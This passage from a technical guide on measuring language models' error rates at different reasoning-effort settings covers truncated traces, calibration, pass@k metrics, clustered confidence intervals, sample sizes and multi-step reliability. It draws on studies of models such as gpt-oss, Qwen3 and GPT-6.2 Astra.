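
Averages over many tests show a more systematic error. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, forced answers were right 53.4% of the time with no reasoning and 73.1% with a limit of 2,000 tokens, and full runs reached 76.9%. An exponential curve through these points gives 62.0% at 500 tokens and 76.3% at 4,000, but Wang and colleagues measured 65.5% and 75.0%. The curve is too low early and too high later, as one would expect if reasoning improves accuracy quickly on some questions and slowly on others. The quick questions raise the average early and the slow ones hold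 it back later, which a curve with a single rate cannot reproduce. An evaluator who needs an error rate to within a point or two should measure it close to the reasoning length of interest.

### Why a good average says little about one question

Average accuracy can rise smoothly even when accuracy on individual questions does not. On Qwen3-14B's fitted curve, the gap between accuracy and its ceiling halves about every 960 tokens. The chance of a right answer could be rising gradually on every question. The same curve could also arise if each question that benefits from reasoning switches from wrong to right at a single moment, with half of the remaining ones switching in each stretch of 960 tokens. Stopping a little earlier would make every answer slightly less reliable in the first case, while in the second it would make a few answers wrong and leave the rest unchanged.

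Some answers also change from right to wrong as the model keeps reasoning. Carlon and colleagues took 176 of Qwen3-14B's MMLU-Pro traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them off at 512 tokens and forced an answer. That answer was right 26.1% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess among ten options.

The model then continued from the same 512 tokens, with room for tens of thousands more. It reached the right answer 31.2% of the time and the original wrong answer 51.1% of the time. Many of the errors therefore seem to have come from the question or the opening of the trace, and a longer trace would not reliably have fixed them. An evaluator needs to run each question repeatedly to find out which ones produce such errors.

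### Low effort compared with a shortened high-effort run

Carlon and colleagues tested whether cutting a model's high-effort traces short gives the same error rate as running the model in a faster mode. If it does, an evaluator could estimate the fast mode's error rate from a single high-effort run. They ran both gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort, three times per question. For each low- or medium-effort run, they noted how many tokens the model used before it stopped, and cut the high-effort run on the same question at that length. If the high-effort run had already finished, which was rare, they used its whole trace. They obtained both answers in the same way, with the effort setting for the answer itself fixed at medium.

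| Model | Test | Lower setting | Accuracy at lower setting | Accuracy of high effort, cut at the same length | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA Diamond | low | 55.9% | 41.4% | 14.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA Diamond | medium | 64.9% | 47.5% | 17.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MMLU-Pro | low | 64.2% | 43.3% | 20.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MMLU-Pro | medium | 72.4% | 54.4% | 18.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA Diamond | low | 65.0% | 41.4% | 23.6 |
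| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA Diamond | medium | 68.5% | 44.9% | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MMLU-Pro | low | 75.5% | 49.2% | 26.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MMLU-Pro | medium | 79.1% | 54.9% | 24.2 |

An evaluator using cut traces would have predicted a 59% error rate for gpt-oss-120b at low effort on GPQA Diamond, but the actual rate was 35%. The only safe way to place a fast mode on the curve is to run it. Cut traces are the right evidence when a developer puts a hard limit on the length of a slow mode's reasoning.

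Low effort's advantage came mostly from finishing sooner. Carlon and colleagues compared the settings at 512 tokens and sorted the pairs of runs by which had finished. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, low effort was 19.0 points more accurate than high effort at that point. In 74% of pairs, only the low-effort run had finished, and these pairs contributed 15.8 of the 19.0 points. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed the other 3.2. Across all eight comparisons, such pairs contributed between -1.0 and 3.2 points, and the difference between unfinished runs was not statistically clear in any of them.

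High reasoning effort needs a large enough token limit to match the accuracy of low effort. On Omni-MATH-2, a set of maths problems without answer options, gpt-oss-120b's low setting was 19.8 points more accurate than its high setting at 1,024 tokens and 8.0 points more accurate at 4,096. When Carlon and colleagues let high effort finish, it could be the most accurate setting. They ran each of these problems only once per setting, and another model graded the answers.

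Training a model to be brief has a similar effect. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to leave out unproductive reasoning. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it solved 27 more problems from a hard set than the original model did. The two were level with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, and the original was ahead with no limit.

*Concise-9B* measured both models with forced answers. A hard limit on output can make accuracy look far worse. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), clipping a small Qwen model's output at 2,048 tokens lowered its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, with 93% of runs reaching the limit. Two versions of the model trained to use about that many tokens scored 61.0% and 62.3%.

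### Whether low effort works like a lower threshold

If low effort lowers a model's threshold but not its drift rate, unfinished runs at low and high effort should give about equally good answers after the same number of tokens, and high effort should give better answers once the runs finish. The results of Carlon and colleagues fit both predictions.

A lower threshold would also explain part of the advantage of finished runs. A run stops by itself because its evidence has become strong, while a cut comes at an arbitrary moment. In the drift diffusion model with a drift rate and noise of 1, a decision with a threshold of 1 is wrong 12% of the time. A decision with a much higher threshold, cut at the moment the first one stopped, is wrong 22% of the time. The gap is about 6 points if the first decision has a threshold of 0.5, and about 10 points if it has a threshold of 1.5. The gaps for gpt-oss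 were larger, but the tests had more than two options, which leaves more room for a difference.

This is weaker evidence for an unchanged drift rate than it may seem, because few low-effort runs were still going at 512 tokens, and they were mostly on hard questions. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, the comparison of unfinished runs covers 63 questions, and its 95% interval extends from 1.6 points in favour of high effort to 22.8 in favour of low. The comparison could easily miss a real difference in the quality of the reasoning.

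Unlike a lower threshold, a lower effort setting changes how the model reasons as well as when it stops. Carlon and colleagues trained a simple classifier that identified the effort setting from the first 64 tokens of a trace with 70% accuracy, where chance is 33%. Low-effort traces of gpt-oss-20b opened with more digits and mathematical symbols and fewer mentions of alternative approaches. Lowering the threshold alone would not produce these differences, because low-effort and high-effort traces would then be indistinguishable until the first of them stopped.

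### Wrong answers held with near-certainty

A lower threshold should also reduce the AI model's confidence. In the drift diffusion model, someone who stops on weak evidence should have only modest confidence in their answer, whether it is right or wrong. The gpt-oss models instead put almost all their probability on whichever option they had chosen.

At low effort on GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b gave 208 wrong answers over the three sets of runs. In 99.6% of them, it gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000. The same was true of 12.4% of the wrong answers from high-effort runs cut at the same length. Across all eight comparisons, the share of wrong answers in which the correct option fell below this threshold was between 80% and 100% for finished lower-effort runs and between 0.3% and 25% for cut high-effort runs.

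Whether lower effort looks better or worse therefore depends on how the evaluator scores confidence. Under log loss, which punishes confident errors severely and without an upper limit, the high-effort runs that were cut short scored better in all eight comparisons. Under the Brier score, which limits the penalty for any one answer, the lower-effort settings scored better in seven of the eight.

The near-certainty may be due more to the runs having finished than to low effort. Carlon and colleagues compared finished runs with unfinished ones, and a finished trace has usually settled on an answer, which the model then only has to repeat. Wrong answers from finished high-effort runs may have equally high probabilities. Either way, a user of the fast mode cannot rely on these probabilities to identify its errors.

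### The trap of looking only at long runs

The accuracy of unfinished runs is easy to misread. The table splits the Qwen3-14B results on MMLU-Pro into finished and unfinished runs. The accuracy of finished runs can be calculated from the other figures that Carlon and colleagues report.

| Reasoning tokens | Runs unfinished | Accuracy of unfinished runs | Accuracy of finished runs | Accuracy of all runs |
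|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.4% | none finished | 50.4% |
| 512 | 80.6% | 52.4% | 92% | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 31.0% | 50.3% | 80% | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 5.8% | 51.7% | 78% | 76.6% |

Accuracy across all 500 questions rose by 26 points over 8,000 tokens of reasoning. Someone who looked only at unfinished runs would conclude that the reasoning achieved nothing, and someone who looked only at finished runs would conclude that it made the model worse.

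The groups change as the limit rises because the model finishes easy questions first. The runs still going at 8,192 tokens are on the 29 questions that were hardest for it to settle, and those runs would probably have been much less accurate at the start than the average run. A fair comparison includes every question at every length, as the last column does.

The split also shows how the effect of a limit differs from the guessing that Ratcliff and Kang found in very hurried people. In both cases, the overall error rate is a weighted average of the error rates for two kinds of answer, and it rises when the worse kind becomes more common. But very hurried people's guesses were at chance, whereas Qwen3-14B's unfinished runs were right about half the time on questions with ten options. An evaluator who treated unfinished runs as guesses would predict far too many errors.

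### Wrong answers and long traces

Wrong answers usually come with longer traces than right ones. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found this in nearly all the models it examined, even among responses far too short to have hit the token limit. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports the same for three sets of maths problems. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), two models' wrong answers on one maths test averaged more than 6,000 tokens, while their right answers averaged fewer than 3,000. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), traces shorter than 256 tokens led to the right answer more than 80% of the time, while traces longer than 1,024 tokens did so less than 30% of the time.

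Shortening the traces would not necessarily help. Hard questions cause both long traces and errors, so the two would be correlated even if every extra token were useful. *Concise-9B* found that accuracy rose with the token limit, while longer traces from the same models were less often right. It attributes the benefit of a higher limit to letting long traces finish.

Comparing several attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. *ShorterBetter* (2025) did this with 150 maths problems and two small models, which attempted each problem ten times. Among problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes missed, wrong attempts were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. This may be because a model that has gone wrong keeps checking and restarting, or gets stuck in a loop.

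People also tend to make slow errors when nobody hurries them, which psychologists usually attribute to a drift rate that varies from trial to trial. Measurable differences between trials do not seem to fully explain these errors, though. *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability* added information about each trial to the diffusion model. If that information accounted for slow errors, the estimates of random variation in drift should have fallen, but they hardly changed.

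People and models differ on longer problems. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared them on the same visual puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule and fills in a grid. The models tended to produce longer reasoning traces on puzzles that took people longer. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' traces were longer when they failed. Some people appear to have given up early. In the fastest quarter of human failures, the median person made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter.

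Each model in that study tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models. The result was also less clear on a test of relational reasoning, where each model made only five to eight errors. *ShorterBetter* provides stronger evidence that a single model's reasoning tends to be longer when it fails, though the two models it tested are small and old.

The models in all these results had little or no limit on how long they could reason. Rafiei and Rahnev found that under strong time pressure, people's errors become faster than their correct answers. An evaluator can look for the same reversal in a fast mode by comparing the lengths of repeated low-effort attempts at the same question. If the wrong attempts are shorter than the right ones, the model is probably stopping too soon, and a higher effort setting may correct some of the errors. If the wrong attempts are longer,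 the model had already gone wrong while it still had room to reason, and more tokens are less likely to help.

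## Estimating the error rate of a fast mode

To measure a fast mode's error rate, an evaluator has to run the fast mode itself, because cutting a slow mode's traces short gives a different rate. The evaluator also has to choose the questions, decide how many times to run each one, and work out how far the measured rate could be from the true one.

### The procedure

1. Draw questions from the kind of work the model will do, in realistic proportions.
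2. Keep the prompts, tools, token limit and sampling settings the same, and change only the effort setting.
3. Run every question several times at each setting.
4. Compare the settings question by question.
5. Calculate an interval that allows for related questions.

An estimated error rate depends on the mix of questions in the test. Suppose a model gets 1% of look-ups and 10% of calculations wrong, and users' requests are 80% look-ups and 20% calculations. Its error rate in use is 2.8%, but a test with equal numbers of each would give an estimate of 5.5%.

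Each question needs several runs because a language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so it can get the same question right once and wrong the next time. A model with a 5% error rate might always fail the same 5% of questions, or it might fail every question 5% of the time. An evaluator who runs each question only once can't tell these two cases apart.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, to get steadier results unless the model will be used at that lower temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 100% across a test. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variation between runs but triples the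 variance between questions, which rerunning the same questions cannot reduce.

### The design of Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models at several effort levels on 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. Four people tried each original, and a family stayed in the test only if at least three of them answered correctly.

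Each model answered every prompt six times at each effort level tested, without tools or a system prompt, which makes 3,264 answers per setting. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded them against reference answers. Kelly and colleagues then calculated three scores for each prompt from c, the number of correct answers out of six:

pass@1 = c/6

pass@4 = 1 - C(6 - c, 4)/C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

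C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, or zero if n is smaller than k. There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six. Pass@4 is the share of those choices that include at least one correct answer, and pass^4 is the share in which all four are correct.

| Correct answers out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
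| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a model makes one mistake in six attempts at a prompt, pass@4 is still 100% but pass^4 falls to a third. Averaged over all the prompts, pass@4 measures how often at least one of four attempts is right, and pass^4 how often all four are.

Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that models tend to get wrong. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and every variant had to pass a similar test with seven models. GPT-6.2 Astra was in neither group, so the prompts weren't chosen for its particular mistakes, but its error rates and the difference between its settings still shouldn't be applied to ordinary requests.

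### GPT-6.2 Astra at two effort levels

Kelly and colleagues ran GPT-6.2 Astra at low and extra-high effort, the highest level they tested for it.

| Measure | Extra-high effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning tokens | 204 | 14 |
| Error rate on a single attempt | 2.2% (±1.5) | 5.1% (±1.9) |
| pass@4 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| pass^4 | 97.5% | 90.7% |

(The figures after the ± signs are 95% intervals, in percentage points.)

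The error rate more than doubled at low effort, but the chance of failing four attempts in a row stayed at 2.1%. Most of the added errors are therefore inconsistent, meaning that they occur on prompts the model sometimes gets right. Some may be consistent, because the average could stay the same if some prompts became harder and others became easier.

The difference between pass@4 and pass^4 is the chance that four attempts include both right and wrong answers. It is 0.4 percentage points at extra-high effort and 7.2 at low effort. The formulas for the two measures imply that the model gave mixed answers on about two to four of the 544 prompts at extra-high effort and on about 39 to 59 at low effort.

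A rerun may fix an inconsistent error. When the model answers wrongly at low effort, the chance that the next three attempts are also wrong is 2.1 divided by 5.1, or 41%, so at least one of the three is right 59% of the time. At extra-high effort, three reruns would produce at least one right answer after fewer than one in ten errors. Reruns only help someone who can tell which answer is right, for example by running a program's tests.

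Failures at low effort cluster on certain prompts. The measured pass^4 is 90.7%, but it would be about 81% (0.949^4) if errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt. A user who asks the same kind of thing every day might therefore see far more errors than average, or almost none.

A fast mode can add errors that recur when the prompt is rerun. On the same prompts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an error rate of 8.3% at maximum effort and 20.7% at low effort. Its chance of failing a prompt four times in a row rose from 5.5% to 13.6%, so about two-thirds of the added errors would have recurred in each of three reruns.

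Reruns can also be nearly useless on hard tasks. Sun and colleagues used repeated runs on DeepSWE, the set of long software tasks, to estimate how much a second attempt helps after a reliable check finds that the first one failed.

| Model | Two attempts at low effort | Low, then extra-high | Two attempts at extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 57.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% |

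Another low-effort attempt could solve almost none of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna had failed at low effort. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well with one attempt at each effort level as with two at extra-high effort, and it cost an average of $3.80 per task instead of $6.04.

Six runs are too few to prove that an error is consistent. A model with a 20% chance of getting a question right will fail all six attempts about a quarter of the time. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, makes the general point that a model may still have a small chance of solving a question that nobody has seen it solve. Repeated runs can therefore give a useful minimum for the share of questions a model can ever solve, but not a useful maximum.

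It also helps to record the wrong answers themselves. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, measures how often all of a system's attempts at a case reach the same verdict, right or wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer six times, a majority vote among its answers will not correct the error. Six different wrong answers suggest that the model is guessing. An evaluator should also check the reference answer for any question that a model always fails. When another model audited wrong answers from 18 models, it judged about 3% of them possibly correct or defensible. The share could be higher among the few prompts that the best models fail.

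### Intervals that respect related questions

The 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's low-effort error rate is 3.2% to 7.0%. Kelly and colleagues calculated their intervals with a family-clustered bootstrap, in which software repeatedly draws 136 families at random from the original 136, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error rate each time. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Because the method draws whole families, it doesn't count four versions of one problem as four separate pieces of evidence.

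An evaluator who treated all 3,264 answers as independent would get an interval of ±0.8 points, less than half as wide as the correct one. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of the same mistake on programming problems. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems and found that pooling the runs made the typical interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

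The pooled interval was also about twice as wide as it should be for a different purpose, estimating how well a model does on those 99 problems alone. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on a fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider population of similar questions generalized accuracy. An interval for benchmark accuracy only has to account for variation between runs, while one for generalized accuracy must also allow for the chance that the sampled questions were unusually easy or hard. Anyone predicting a fast mode's errors on future requests needs an interval for generalized accuracy.

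Related questions can matter even more than repeated runs. Miller recalculated the standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, for Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

Low error rates cause a further problem. If a fast mode makes no errors on 136 independent questions, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if errors were impossible. The Wilson interval has an upper limit of 2.7% in this case. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on small samples and recommends the Wilson interval for answers that are simply right or wrong.

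### How many questions to ask

Suppose an evaluator expects error rates like GPT-6.2 Astra's and wants to be able to tell them apart. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With different questions at each setting and one run per question, the number needed per setting is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)) / (p₁ - p₂)²

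where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 5.1% and 2.2%, n is about 650 independent questions per setting. Because the difference is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many.

Pairing, or asking the same questions at both settings, reduces the number of questions needed because questions that are hard for both no longer add noise to the comparison. Suppose both settings always fail on the same 2% of questions and their other errors never overlap. The settings then disagree on only 3.3% of questions, and about 300 questions are enough. If the two settings' errors were unrelated, pairing would barely reduce the number needed.

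Researchers differ on how much reruns help. Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited reruns would narrow their intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the typical model, because about 80% of problems were always or never solved. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that reruns often help a lot. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming questions, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable with one run and no pairing. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4.

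These results are compatible, because Zhou and colleagues measured the uncertainty in one model's score, while Wang measured the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores. Comparing models on the same questions removes much of the variation due to question difficulty, so a larger share of the remaining noise comes from differences between runs. Zhou and colleagues also used a fairly low temperature, which reduces that kind of noise. An evaluator comparing a model's fast and slow modes is also measuring a difference, and should usually run the questions more than once.

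The scores for GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort imply that differences between runs account for roughly 40% of the total variance. The evaluator would need about 140 questions with six runs per question at each setting, under the same assumption about overlap as before.

| Design | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| Different questions at each setting, one run each | about 650 per setting |
| Same questions at both settings, one run each | about 300 |
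| Same questions at both settings, six runs each | about 140 |

These numbers go back up if the questions come in families of related questions. The standard correction multiplies the number of questions by 1 + (m - 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within families for the 12 best models. With families of four, the first design would then need about 830 to 1,040 questions.

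*Humanity's First Exam* combines pairing, reruns and families. Treating the two intervals for GPT-6.2 Astra as separate samples, which ignores the pairing, gives a 95% interval of 0.5 to 5.3 points for the increase in errors at low effort. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain by about a factor of ten. Using the pairing would probably narrow the interval.

When budgets are limited, the best number of runs per question depends on how much a new question costs compared with another run. Zhou and colleagues calculated that five runs per question were best on their benchmark if writing and checking a new question cost about 88 times as much as one run. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs per question to estimate how much of the variation comes from reruns. Reporting pass^4 requires at least four runs per question.

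An evaluator who compares every effort level with every other also needs to guard against false alarms. Five levels make ten pairs, and if each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 40%. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that corrects for this and also calculates sample sizes for settings that tend to fail on the same questions.

### What the error rate implies for a ten-step job

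A small difference in error rate can matter a lot when a model has to get many steps right in a row. Suppose a job has ten steps, any error ruins it, and errors are independent. A model with a 5.1% error rate per step would finish 0.949¹⁰, or about 59%, of its jobs correctly. With a 2.2% error rate, it would finish about 80%. Its chance of finishing a job correctly would fall below half at 14 steps with the higher error rate and at 32 with the lower one.

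These figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Far more jobs succeed if errors cluster, so that a few jobs go wrong at every step and the rest go perfectly, and fewer succeed if errors are spread out so that no job contains more than one.

| How errors fall across ten-step jobs | 5.1% errors per step | 2.2% errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same few jobs | 95% succeed | 98% succeed |
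| Independently | 59% succeed | 80% succeed |
| Never two in one job | 49% succeed | 78% succeed |

An error rate of 5.1% is compatible with success on anything from half the jobs to nearly all of them, depending on how much the errors cluster. The errors in *Humanity's First Exam* cluster across repeated attempts at the same prompt. But a real job has different steps, and errors on the four related prompts in a family were only weakly correlated.

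Evidence from longer tasks suggests that assuming independent errors is often too pessimistic. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of up to 20 connected operations. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it did them separately, almost exactly GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate at low effort. If its errors were independent, it would succeed on 35% of chains of 20, but it succeeded on 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from more lenient grading, because the test checks only a chain's end result and the earlier steps that later ones depend on. The rest probably arises because a model that succeeds early in a chain tends to succeed later too.

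Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *CaveBench*, which uses a different kind of task. Models looked at images from inside a simulated apparatus and had to work out which controls someone had operated outside it. GPT-6.1 Sol got 83.7% of one-step questions right. If it had the same independent chance of getting each step right in longer questions, it would have got 34% of six-step questions completely right, but it got 68.0%.

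Errors can also make later errors more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents rarely caught their own mistakes and often failed to recover from the first one. A model that starts with a wrong assumption may get every later step wrong. These later errors do no further harm if the job was already lost, but otherwise they make recovery harder. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models' accuracy per step changes over a long task, so an error rate measured on separate questions may not match even the average rate per step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that the independence of errors is a useful starting assumption but not an established law, and that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

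To measure the success rate on ten-step jobs, an evaluator should therefore run whole jobs at each effort setting and count each job as one question in the procedure above. The success rate calculated from single steps is still useful for comparison. If whole jobs succeed more often than that, the model is recovering from errors or making them in clusters, and running the same jobs repeatedly can help show which.

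## Finding which tasks and which kinds of error a fast mode affects

A single error rate can hide large differences between tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* tests models on easy prompts grouped into 136 families of four. Kelly and colleagues sorted the families into four categories and compared each model's results at low effort with those at its highest tested effort. They measured family pass^4, the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on four attempts each. One wrong answer among the 16 counts as a failure, so the measure magnifies small differences in accuracy. Over the whole test, Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy on a single attempt fell from 95.6% at high effort to 90.9% at low effort, while its family pass^4 fell from 80.5% to 63.1%.

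| Model and effort | Maths and symbols (40 families) | Reasoning and language (18) | Space and position (27) | Vision (51) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 55.1% | 63.1% | 67.9% | 66.8% | 63.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, extra high | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 57.2% | 88.9% | 72.3% | 83.7% | 74.3% |
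| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, extra high | 93.3% | 83.7% | 62.4% | 47.9% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, low | 85.5% | 88.9% | 50.4% | 62.1% | 70.2% |

Gemini 4 Carbon lost 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3.1 on vision. The mathematical and symbolic tasks make up 29% of the test but account for 12.5 of the 17.4 points the model lost overall. A developer who relied on the average would overestimate the extra errors from low effort if their users mostly send photos, and underestimate them if their users mostly want lists sorted.

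All 18 models in the main comparison did better on mathematical and symbolic tasks at their highest effort. On vision tasks, eight of the 18 did better at low effort. Gemini 4 Hydrogen had the largest reversal, 14.2 points, and its low-effort score is just above the 95% interval for its extra-high score (34.9% to 60.6%). Some of this reversal is probably luck, because it is the most extreme of 18 comparisons. The other seven reversals were between 0.2 and 4.5 points, small enough to be chance.

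When tasks are divided into finer categories, the benefit of extra reasoning varies widely. Across the 18 models, the highest effort raised family pass^4 by an average of 28.5 points on instructions that forbid something or demand a strict format, and by 26.0 points on reordering or editing strings of characters. The average gain was only 1.9 points for counting objects in a picture and 2.0 for interpreting arrows. A model can write out the letters of a word one at a time and check them, but writing more text does not help it see a picture better. Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the wrong answers from the highest-effort runs by cause and attributed 73% of them to visual errors.

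How much accuracy a model loses at low effort also depends on how much it still reasons. The table groups the 12 best models by their average number of reasoning tokens at low effort.

| Average reasoning tokens at low effort | Number of models | Change in family pass^4 from highest to low effort (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 32 | 5 | -32.3 to -17.4 |
| 65 to 125 | 4 | -14.2 to -2.5 |
| 252 to 787 | 3 | -2.0 to +1.3 |

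Providers count tokens differently, and the pattern does not hold among the smaller models. Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 752 tokens at low effort and still lost 30.7 points. Results from a single model are better evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning tokens, 36.6% with an average of 1,000 and 44.7% with 3,473. Even on vision, its score rose from 14.9% with no reasoning to 30.5% at low effort, then stopped improving. The largest increase in errors may therefore come from switching reasoning off rather than shortening it.

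### Reading an eye chart

Reasoning can matter a great deal for some visual tasks. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested four AI models on a kind of eye chart for people who don't read the Roman alphabet. It contains only the letter E, turned to face up, down, left or right, and the reader names each direction. Four charts had all 61 letters facing the same way, two had a mixture, and a seventh had ordinary letters as a control. The researchers uploaded the charts to each model's consumer chat app in its Fast and Thinking modes, and collected 50,420 judgments of single letters.

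| Model | Accuracy in Fast mode | Accuracy in Thinking mode | Most common wrong answer in Fast mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% | right (73% of errors) |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% | right (59%) |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% | down (80%) |
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% | right (53%) |

Someone who tested only Grok would conclude that this task needs a slow mode, but GPT's results suggest that it doesn't. Grok's median time rose from 8 seconds in its fast mode to 85 in its slow mode, while GPT already took 70 seconds in Fast mode. The researchers did not log the exact model version in every session, and an app's two modes may run different models, so the modes may differ in more than the amount of reasoning.

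GPT's decline is less certain than its narrow confidence intervals suggest. On charts where every letter faced the same way, the models usually gave all the letters the same answer, so one misread chart could produce 61 errors. GPT made 307 more errors in Thinking mode than in Fast mode, about as many as five misread charts could produce.

Grok's errors resemble the effect of a biased starting point in the drift diffusion model. A printed E normally faces right, and when Grok erred in Fast mode, it tended to answer "right". More evidence can overcome this kind of bias. With a drift rate and noise of 1, a person who starts at -0.5, closer to the wrong answer, errs on 36% of trials with a threshold of 1 but on only 5% with a threshold of 2. Claude's errors are more like those on a question where the evidence itself favours the wrong answer. On the upward-facing chart, Claude got none of the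 letters right in Fast mode and 35.1% in Thinking mode, and mostly called them "down".

These errors were also much more consistent than GPT-6.2 Astra's extra errors at low effort in *Humanity's First Exam*. In Fast mode, Gemini gave a single answer for the whole chart in 96% of trials with uniform charts, although it was right on only 43.0% of letters overall. Fast mode was the least accurate mode in the study, so a user who took this agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

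How much accuracy a model loses in fast mode can also depend on the prompt. When the prompt included a rule for working out which way a letter faces, the accuracy gap between Grok's two modes shrank from 42.8 points to 21.7. The same rule lowered the accuracy of Claude and Gemini in both modes, so a prompt that helps one model's fast mode may not help another's.

### Web research, estimation and grading

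A slow mode does not always make fewer errors. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* reports agents' scores on more than 150 web research tasks, such as finding data sets and checking facts. GPT-5 scored 49.6% at low effort, 48.6% at medium and 48.1% at high, while its cost per task rose from $0.25 to $0.39. Gemini 3 Flash also did worse at high effort, Claude Opus 4.5 did about the same, and only Claude Opus 4.6 improved.

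A week later, after Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by 4.5 points, FutureSearch published *Anthropic is the only frontier lab where more reasoning helps performance*. That conclusion no longer held when FutureSearch updated its leaderboard of 169 tasks in June 2026, because newer models from OpenAI and Google also did better at high effort.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.6% | 48.1% |
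| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.8% | not listed | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.7% | not listed | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.4% | 53.2% | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | not listed | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.7% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | not listed | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.3% | 47.4% | 50.2% |

The declines for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash are too small to show that extra reasoning did harm. If each of the 169 tasks were scored as right or wrong, a score near 50% would have a 95% interval of about ±7.5 points. Using the same tasks at both settings reduces the uncertainty in the difference, but probably not enough to make a change of 1.5 points meaningful. The published score for Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort fell by 1.7 points, from 53.1% to 51.4%, between the original article and the June leaderboard.

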